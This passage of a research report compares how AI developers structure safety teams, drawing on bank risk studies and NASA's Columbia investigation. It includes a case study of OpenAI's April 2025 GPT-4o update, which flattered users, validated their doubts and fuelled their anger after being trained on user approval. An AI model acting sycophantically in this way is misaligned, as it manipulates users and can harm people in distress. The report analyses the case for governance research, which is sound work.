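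Self-selection is a serious problem too. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The missing people could bias the results in either direction, because contented staff may see little reason to talk to a researcher, while those with the worst stories may have signed the strictest agreements. Recruitment is hard even for less sensitive subjects. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), for example, ended up with ten interviews.

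Evidence about frontier safety staff is narrower still. Eleven of the letter's 13 signatories came from one company, and most of the detailed public criticism comes from people who had resigned or been dismissed by OpenAI. But these critics usually name their employer and describe particular events, so the company can respond and outsiders can sometimes check what they say. Ali's interviewees had less reason to impress an audience, but nobody can check their accounts because the researchers disguised the people and the companies.

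Anonymity also makes it hard to compare structures. A reader can't tell whether the interviewees with a review committee had a central office like Microsoft's, or whether the frustrated ones worked in product teams. Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed relied on interviews. Only three used contextual inquiry (observing people at work), and only two ran controlled experiments. To find out whether a reporting line matters, researchers would need to follow similar teams under different managers, or one team before and after a move. Google's January 2024 transfer would suit such a study because nearly all of the team moved together.

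## Is a safety team more effective when it is independent or when it is embedded?

Embedded staff probably find problems earlier, while independent staff are probably harder to overrule. The evidence here comes from banks and NASA, not AI developers. It favours independence for anyone who may have to stop a launch, but NASA's experience also suggests that an independent team achieves little without its own technical skill and funding.

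An embedded team works inside the research or product group whose work it checks. An independent team reports to managers who don't run that work. A company can partly combine the two, for example by seating a safety researcher with the engineers who train a model while someone outside research decides her pay and promotion.

### The case for embedding

Many decisions that affect safety are made months before a launch. Suppose a company's proposed training data for a new model include thousands of detailed protocols for growing dangerous viruses. A safety researcher on the training team can ask her colleagues to remove them that week. A reviewer who first sees the finished model can only ask the company to retrain it, at great expense, or to add safeguards. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* gives this as the main argument for OpenAI's July 2026 merger of safety and research.

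Embedded staff also tend to know more, because they see failed training runs and hear doubts that engineers never write down. Independent reviewers often see only what the group under review chooses to show them, and may not realise it. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, includes this among the known weaknesses of separate oversight in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022).

A late veto is also hard to use. Two weeks before a launch, the company may already have promised the product to customers, so a reviewer who objects is asking the chief executive to break that promise. If he overrules her, other staff learn that her objections have little effect. An embedded researcher can avoid some of these confrontations by getting small changes made during development.

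But small changes are easy to win because they take little time or effort. When a researcher asks for a change that would delay the model by a month, the manager who has to deliver the model decides both whether to accept it and whether she gets promoted. She may well drop the request before anyone rejects it, particularly if she has worked on the model for a year and wants it to succeed. Outsiders would then see a team with no disagreements. Meta took this risk in 2023 when it moved most of its Responsible AI team into the organisation that built its generative products.

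### The case for independence

The main argument for independence is that people with a launch target are poor judges of whether to launch. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that holding a model back would be extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that its safeguards are good enough. This can bias even honest people, because most test results leave room for judgment, and someone who wants to launch will tend to read the doubtful ones favourably.

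An independent team can also look at a company's total risk. If ten product groups each have their own safety specialist, each specialist may reasonably accept a small risk without knowing about the other nine. If something goes wrong, each of the ten managers can say their part met the standard. A single head of safety can add up the risks, and the board knows whom to question after a failure.

However, an independent team can still have no influence. It may report to someone outside research but lack the authority to delay a model, or the knowledge to argue with the people who built it. A reviewer who doesn't understand how engineers trained a model can't easily tell a reassuring test from a weak one, and may approve the launch because she can't prove anything is wrong. Engineers may also start to treat safety as somebody else's job. To avoid this, the company has to hire reviewers who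 are skilled enough to work on the models, and give them computing power and early access to new models.

### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies try to get both sets of benefits by dividing the work among three groups, known as the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who create a risk, who also manage it. The second is a separate department, such as risk or compliance, that advises them and challenges their decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. In a bank, for example, a lending manager decides on loans, the risk department sets limits on them, and the auditors check whether the limits work and whether staff follow them.

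The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of those who had heard of the model said that their organisation followed it. Its popularity isn't good evidence that it works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk, only studies of internal audit. In one of these, involving 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. Critics say that the model gives a false sense of security because sharing responsibility among several people leaves nobody really in charge.

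In Schuett's version for AI companies, the first line runs from research leads and product managers up to one executive, such as the chief technology officer. He advises against splitting first-line responsibility between executives. The second line is mainly risk, legal and compliance staff, and a chief risk officer is responsible for the whole process. Large technology companies already have internal auditors but need to assign some of them to examine AI's effects on society, while smaller laboratories need to set up internal audit.

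He suggests that companies should generally not give second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because those teams rarely see managing risk as their job. This was reasonable in 2022, but it fits today's frontier safety teams less well. Staff who test models against a written threshold and recommend whether to go ahead are already managing risk, and few people in a typical compliance department could judge their results.

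Schuett's later paper is about the third line, internal audit. Most directors work part-time and learn about the company from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and a head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust that estimate. Auditors could also sit in on meetings where staff discuss test results, check that the company's compliance isn't just a formality, and take complaints from employees who are afraid to go to their managers. Schuett accepts that auditors slow things down, that senior managers can win them over, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can spot a bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that, when staffing the function, a company has to balance the auditors' independence against the security of its technical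 secrets.

When Schuett revised the paper in 2024, frontier developers did not appear to have a chief risk officer, an internal audit function or a risk committee of the board. He noted that neither OpenAI's Preparedness team nor Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council looked at risk as a whole. The table compares the model with OpenAI's arrangements in November 2026.

| Part of the model | What it requires | Closest match at OpenAI | Weakness |
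|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Builders manage the risks they create | Research and product teams; Mia Glaese for research | Glaese also manages the safety teams |
| Second line | A separate function advises and challenges the builders | Safety Systems runs tests; the Safety Advisory Group reviews them | Safety Systems reports to Glaese; the company's leaders appoint the group and can reject its advice |
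| Third line | Internal audit checks both and reports to the board | No team publicly identified | METR and the other outside assessors do some similar work, but they aren't part of the company |
| Board | Directors oversee all three | Safety and Security Committee | It depends on staff to tell it about problems |

Safety Systems therefore does second-line work even though it is part of the first line. The Safety Advisory Group makes up for some of this lack of independence, though less if many of its members also run research or products.

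### Evidence from banks

The best-known study of independent risk staff is Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They scored large US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, on the strength and independence of their risk management, using measures such as the chief risk officer's rank and pay and the experience of the board's risk committee. They then compared these scores with tail risk, which is roughly how much a company's shares lose on their worst days.

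Companies that scored higher before the 2007–2008 crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. An earlier version of the study, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), covered the 74 largest companies. The published version, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, covers 1995 to 2010 and finds that a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets later, other things being equal.

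The score combines several things, so the study can't isolate the effect of a reporting line. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) tested that effect directly with up to 372 US banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity during the crisis, mostly meaning smaller losses, than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Aebi and colleagues found that more familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, made little difference or went with worse results. If this holds more widely, a company gains little from independent directors unless someone who understands the risks reports to them.

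Neither study proves that independence caused the better results. A cautious chief executive might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid risky mortgages, in which case the executive's caution would explain both. Ellul and Yerramilli used an earlier year's score, but this helps only partly, because a newly worried board could promote the risk officer one year and cut lending the next. Aebi and colleagues measured returns, which are only an indirect guide to how much risk a bank took.

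Companies may also get less from a risk officer they didn't want. After the crisis, US law required large banks to have a chief risk officer and a board risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, which uses this change as a natural experiment, raises the possibility that banks complied but treated the requirement as a nuisance. A developer that created a senior safety post only to satisfy a regulator could treat the post the same way.

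### NASA's safety organisation

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's organisation and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

NASA had safety staff throughout the shuttle programme, but the programme they were checking paid for much of their work, and its managers could decide how much safety support to "buy". One official held four roles across the programme, the Johnson Space Center and NASA headquarters, so he had to independently assess his own activities. Outside reviewers told NASA in 1986, 1990 and 1999 that its safety organisation wasn't independent enough. NASA responded to the 1986 review by creating a new headquarters office, but without direct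 authority over safety work across the agency.

After foam struck the space shuttle Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of it in orbit. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The investigators thought managers should instead have had to prove that the shuttle was safe. The safety staff in the key meetings were "largely silent".

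The investigators compared NASA with organisations they thought handled danger well. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit with about 2,200 technical staff, independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch and is under no cost or schedule pressure. In its programme, 2.9% of launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. But these figures come from a briefing at the corporation's own forum, and military and commercial launches may differ in other ways, such as the rockets they use and how much the customer spends on testing.

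The investigation also contains some evidence for embedding. NASA had separated its system safety engineers from mainstream engineering, and the investigators found that the safety engineers had too little effect on the shuttle's design. The Navy's reactor programme gave safety decisions to the engineers who set the technical requirements, rather than to a separate oversight office, and kept those engineers apart from the managers responsible for cost and schedule.

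The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority. It would set technical standards, analyse hazards itself and verify that each shuttle was ready to fly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said investigator Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

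Only the new authority could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a standard. A strict rule gives little protection if the people it restricts can also grant exceptions to it. NASA had identified 4,222 hazards in its most critical categories and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or 77%. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

The Columbia investigation covered one accident, and the investigators knew how it had ended. The shuttle had flown 87 missions safely between the Challenger disaster in 1986 and Columbia's last flight, under a broadly similar safety structure. A weak structure can therefore look adequate for years, and many other organisations may have the same faults and never have an accident.

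### What carries over to AI developers?

The findings about money probably apply best to frontier safety teams, for whom money largely means computing power. A team that has to ask the head of research for chips to test the head of research's model is in much the same position as NASA's safety staff. A fixed allowance of computing power from the chief executive or the board would help if the company delivered it, which OpenAI reportedly failed to do for Superalignment.

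Long terms in office may also help, because a new head has had little time to learn which of the researchers' assurances have proved reliable. The director of the Navy's reactor programme serves at least eight years, far longer than any head of OpenAI's Preparedness team has held the post.

The bank studies apply less well to AI developers. Kirschenmann (2011), in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, comments that risk management should have a special role in financial firms compared with other companies. Banks also have decades of data on bad loans, so a risk officer can defend a limit with numbers, but nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted attacks. A bank's shareholders bear much of the loss when its bets go wrong, so they have a financial reason to want a strong risk officer. If a model helped someone cause an epidemic, nearly all the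 victims would be outside the company. AI developers therefore need independent checks more than banks do, but have less financial incentive to pay for them.

Strict separation would probably hinder an AI developer's safety team more than it would have hindered NASA's. NASA's engineers worked on a vehicle whose basic design had changed little in 20 years, while AI developers release new models every few months and their safety staff are still inventing the tests. Inventing a good test is research, which is much easier to do alongside the people who train the models.

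### Does the answer differ for bias and for dangerous capabilities?

The answer probably differs between responsible-AI work and frontier safety work, because the two tend to fail at different points. A bias problem often goes unnoticed because nobody with the right knowledge looked for it. An auditor embedded in a product team is more likely to notice, for example, that a hiring tool marks down people who took time off to raise children. A product team can also fix many bias problems after launch, so a wrong release decision is less often permanent, although people already harmed may get no remedy.

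The product team shouldn't choose its own pass mark, though, as Microsoft's 2022 standard allows it to. Turcotte's objection to NASA also applies here. Someone outside the product team could set the limit before the results come in, and an embedded auditor could then do the testing and work on repairs. Written limits may also be useful in themselves. *Risk governance*, another study of US bank holding companies, found significantly better performance among those whose boards adopted risk-appetite practices, which set out how much risk a bank will accept.

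A company may know that a model has dangerous capabilities and release it anyway. It makes only a few such release decisions a year, each is costly to delay, and it may be unable to undo the harm. The people who run the tests still need to work close to the model, but whoever decides that a result is below the threshold, or grants an exception, should not also be responsible for the launch date.

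A 2002 task force suggested a similar arrangement for the shuttle. NASA, its main contractor and an independent safety office would each hold one of three "keys", and no shuttle could fly without all three. The investigators thought the plan was imperfect, but that some independent office had to be able to stop a launch. At an AI developer, the keys could belong to the heads of research, product and safety. The safety key would give little protection if the chief executive could replace its holder the day before a launch, so the board would have to approve any dismissal.

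### What would decide between the two designs?

Which kind of team is more effective depends on how many serious problems it finds and how many of those the company fixes before launch. Suppose a set of models has 100 serious problems. An embedded team that finds 80 and gets half of them fixed removes 40 problems, while an independent team removes 48 if it finds only 60 but gets 80% fixed. The embedded team would do better if it could get more than 60% of its findings fixed. For catastrophic risks, one would count only the gravest problems, since one of them could do more harm than all the others combined.

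Nobody has published either number for any AI developer. Outside assessors could estimate the first by testing finished models and counting what the company's own staff had missed. Estimating the second requires a record of every serious objection and its outcome, including objections that staff settled informally. Leaving those out would make embedded teams look less effective than they are. If the true repair rates were 50% and 80%, researchers would need about 40 objections under each design to be fairly sure of detecting the difference, and one company might take years to produce that many.

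OpenAI could have provided a useful comparison, because it changed its reporting lines on a known date and now has outside assessors working inside the company. But it announced the assessors' first phase in November 2026, four months after the merger, so they have no measurements from before it. The Hugging Face attack also happened within days of the merger news, so any improvement since then could be a response to the attack. Researchers would learn more if a developer let assessors record objections for a year before and a year after its next reorganisation.

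## What is gained and lost by keeping bias work apart from catastrophic-risk work?

Separate teams let specialists concentrate on what they understand and make it harder for managers to move money and staff from one kind of work to the other. The main drawback is that some harms have features of both bias and catastrophic risk, and may end up with no team responsible for them. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, including people in distress.

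### The case for separation

Bias staff and catastrophic-risk staff study different harms and use different methods. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety. Ethics researchers often involved the people a system would affect, which safety researchers almost never did. Safety researchers did most of the work on tracing computations inside a model. Few managers could judge both kinds of work, so a joint team might well have a manager who understood only half of what it did.

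The two kinds of work also have different time scales. In the same comparison, the ethics papers mostly dealt with harm that AI already causes, while the safety papers tried to anticipate harm from future abilities. A joint team would have to choose between handling a complaint that customers made this week and doing research that may matter in three years. The team would usually put the complaint first, which is a good reason to give long-term research its own staff. OpenAI's 2023 division of its safety work followed roughly this logic.

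Weapons-related tests need secrecy too. A list of the laboratory steps where a model gives real help would be useful to an attacker, so a company has to limit who sees it. Bias work benefits from openness, because people rejected by a hiring tool may notice problems its designers missed. If a joint team followed the stricter rules for all its work, it might have to stop consulting them. But a company can restrict access to files without creating a separate department, and Anthropic's Safeguards team already tests for both bias and weapons-related ability.

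People on the ethics side have another reason to want their own budget. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, describes a "distraction argument" that unlikely but extreme dangers draw money, talent and attention away from harm that marginalised people already suffer. It cites Timnit Gebru among the critics of AI safety who make this argument. The engineering side has a "scoping argument" that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a model. A manager who accepted the scoping argument could not be relied on to protect a fairness budget.

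Unequal funding makes this worry more serious. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) interviewed experts about the safety and ethics communities. One said of a conference meant to bring the two together that "the safety groups have money and presence". The paper warns that unifying the communities from the top down could narrow the range of accepted methods.

Suppose a joint team has 40 people working on dangerous capabilities and ten on bias. Before a big launch, its manager moves five of the ten to capability tests for three months. This increases the capability staff by an eighth but halves the bias staff. If the bias staff had their own department, the manager would have had to ask for them. Separation protects bias work less from the chief executive than from the other team, because a small department is easy to abolish. Microsoft abolished its Ethics and Society team when it had seven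 members left.

Separation may protect frontier safety work as well. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that researchers who stay out of the dispute between the fields can shield their funding from political polarisation. The US government has recommended removing references to diversity from NIST's risk framework, so a capability-testing team might prefer not to share a department with fairness staff, though separation would leave the fairness staff more exposed to political pressure.

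### The case for joining them

Methods overlap most where developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. Ethics researchers ask whose preferences count in that training data, and safety researchers ask whether the model has learned from it what people wanted or only how to win their approval. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that between 25% and 38% of the papers that engaged seriously with the other field addressed moral reasoning or the learning of human preferences, compared with about 10% of papers that did not engage with it.

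Researchers in both fields also worry about whether tests measure what they are meant to measure. The same study quotes ethics researchers who complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure. It also quotes safety researchers who found that a tool meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true might only be detecting words like "not". Staff who design bias tests and those who design capability tests could help each other with this problem. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that require a model to treat groups fairly while resisting attempts to get around its safeguards.

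Such a test could reveal when one team's fix creates a problem that the other team is responsible for. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups. For example, a filter for hateful messages might also block people who describe abuse they have received. The team that built the filter would see fewer hateful messages and think it had succeeded, unless someone also checked whose messages were blocked.

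In the study, 59 papers combined the two fields' problems. None of them addressed robustness against attacks, which about a fifth of the other papers covered. A company would probably find joint work on values easier to organise than joint work on security.

Some people who work on safety argue that bias and loss of control can both arise because developers don't fully control what a model learns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the flattering version of ChatGPT "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's rules for the model prohibited flattery. On this view, an ordinary product fault is also a small alignment failure, and the staff who study future failures should want to know how it happened.

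Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that if one group handles fairness and another handles alignment, both can overlook important problems. They recommend working together on particular problems rather than merging the communities, which they say may be neither possible nor desirable. A company could follow this advice by setting up a joint project without changing its reporting lines.

### The GPT-4o update

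OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please users too much "sycophancy". OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

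The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's practice answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and in line with its rules, and the model learns to give answers that score highly. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

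Some invented scores show how a model can end up flattering users without anyone intending it. A user asks about a bad business idea. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 5.4. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release:

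| Check | What it covered | What happened in April |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of usefulness | Mathematics, coding, conversation and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | They did not stop the launch |
| Tests for severe risks | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and similar dangers, for models that may be at the frontier | OpenAI doesn't say whether it ran them on this update |
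| Hands-on trials by staff | How the model feels to use | Some testers said that it felt slightly off |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Test for sycophancy | Flattery and excessive agreement | OpenAI had no such test in its release process |

OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance but had not made this work part of its release process. It says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

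Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a somewhat different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Three said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created an internal messaging channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, some staff noticed a problem before the launch, but OpenAI went ahead because the trial users liked the update. Four employees said those users were also more likely to come back every day.

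Withdrawing the update only partly solved the problem, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March that Sam Altman had also described as too sycophantic. That version had improved at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. In late 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because lonely or troubled people use chatbots more. The safety researchers thought of prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries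 report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and that the idea lapsed for months.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Cases that journalists collect can't show how often this happens or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

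### Model policy and the repairs

Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's model policy team. The Decoder reports that in her last year at the company she led research on how models should respond to people who show signs of emotional dependence or mental illness. Her team was separate from the Model Behavior team, which worked on tone. Neither OpenAI's account nor the Times investigation mentions model policy in connection with the April launch decision, so it is unclear how much her team influenced it.

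After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users try new versions early. It also said that hallucination (made-up information), deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch, even if user trials looked good and staff couldn't measure the problem exactly. This comes close to a release gate for ordinary behaviour, but it has no threshold, and OpenAI didn't say who could block a launch or list bias among its examples.

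Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported in September that OpenAI was starting to send some sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer, because these models follow safety rules more consistently. More than 90 doctors in 30 countries would advise the company. OpenAI also introduced parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and began searching for conversations about suicide. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less likely to validate users. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

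After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures show how many such people a change in ChatGPT's tone can reach, but not that ChatGPT caused their symptoms or attachment.

Commercial pressure remained strong. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* then reported that Vallone was leaving. An expert on distressed users, she had worked on a policy team at OpenAI and went on to join Anthropic's alignment team under Jan Leike. Her move suggests that the boundary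 between the two kinds of work is partly a matter of company habit.

### Who would have owned the problem?

Sycophancy doesn't fit well into either bias work or catastrophic-risk work. The model flattered people of every group, so an ordinary fairness audit would probably have missed it, and flattery is not one of the kinds of dangerous capability that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not users in distress. The table shows who would probably be responsible for sycophancy under four arrangements, inferred from what each company has said about its teams.

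| Arrangement | Likely owner | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate teams under separate managers, as at Google | Product reviewers for harm to users; alignment researchers for the training fault | Reviewers may be unable to change the training, and researchers may know little about distressed users |
| One central office, as at Microsoft | The office for the rule; the product group for applying it | A general rule may not mention emotional reliance until somebody reports harm |
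| One team that tests for many risks, as at Anthropic | Safeguards for the test; Alignment for research on the cause | Two teams still have to agree on a repair |
| Several specialist teams, as at OpenAI in April 2025 | Model Behavior for tone; other safety staff for misuse and crisis replies | Testers could object, but their doubts did not block the launch |

The best argument this case offers for joining the teams is that a joint team might have connected the research on emotional reliance with the new training signal and asked for a sycophancy test before anyone trained the update. But OpenAI had no such test even though its teams were not sharply divided into ethics and safety. The people who tried the model noticed the fault, so a rule allowing the company to delay the release based on their judgment would have mattered more than a better division of expertise.

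Combining the teams also wouldn't give them more time. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Fidji Simo, who oversaw the introduction of parental controls at OpenAI, said new behaviours emerged every week with the features the company launched. However a company arranges its teams, some harms will appear that nobody has listed. It can respond to them sooner by making one person responsible for any problem that no team claims.

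### How far apart are the researchers?

Four studies of publications measure the distance between the two research communities, and they find different kinds of gap.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) asked whether AI safety is mainly about human extinction. Their search, which ended on 1 November 2023, found 2,783 mostly peer-reviewed papers, of which they kept 383. Of the eight types of risk they identified, noisy or unusual data had the most papers and undesirable behaviour had the fewest, including the few on existential risk. Much safety research therefore concerns faults in current systems, as ethics research does. However, the search terms included "robust", which favours work on noisy data, and the review left out most preprints and online forums, where alignment researchers publish a lot.

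Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either the safety or the ethics community, in a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. But 51% of those authors had used keywords from both fields across their papers, so the communities may overlap more than that figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller also found that 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two communities, and concluded that contact depends on a few people. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration is not due to the divide. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks.

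In a 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers said about the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged from it. Of the remaining 163, they judged that 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 brought their problems together and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Such attacks appeared in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers. A language model first sorted the papers. When the two researchers checked 272 of them, they agreed with it only moderately until they had read its reasons and changed some of their own answers. "Disengaged" may be too strong for many of the papers classed that way, since someone who writes about noisy data has little reason to discuss workplace discrimination.

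*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to company practice. Strauss and colleagues selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six US universities. Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and Strauss and colleagues say that only academics now give attention to ethics and bias. This is probably an overstatement, because their charts leave out categories with few papers and their sample excludes system cards, where companies report some of their bias results.

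Their finding on behaviour is directly relevant to the GPT-4o case. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted six company papers and 16 academic ones on subjects such as sycophancy and persuasion, and none on addiction to a chatbot or relationships with one. They searched titles and abstracts for words like "sycophancy" and "addictive", so they could have missed a paper about loneliness or dependence. Even if they missed half the papers on behaviour, such work would still be a very small share of the companies' research.

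### What can papers show about a company?

Publication data can show which problems a company's researchers discuss in public and how likely its new recruits are to have worked with the other community. It can't show who reviews a product, whom the reviewer reports to or whether anyone listens to the reviewer. Co-authorship is also an unreliable guide to how a company is organized, since co-authors may work in different departments and people who share an office may never publish together.

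The data also leave out confidential work, such as weapons-related tests and legal advice on discrimination. Strauss and colleagues found signs that companies published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that competition may be a reason. A drop in papers on bias could therefore mean that a company did less of this work or that it stopped publishing it.

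OpenAI's record in the spring of 2025 shows that counting papers can be misleading. In March, its researchers published findings on heavy ChatGPT users, so someone who judged the company by its publications would have thought it was dealing with emotional reliance. A month later, it released the GPT-4o update without testing for sycophancy. The Model Behavior testers came closest to catching the fault. They tried the model and said what they thought of it, and this work would not have appeared in any of these studies.
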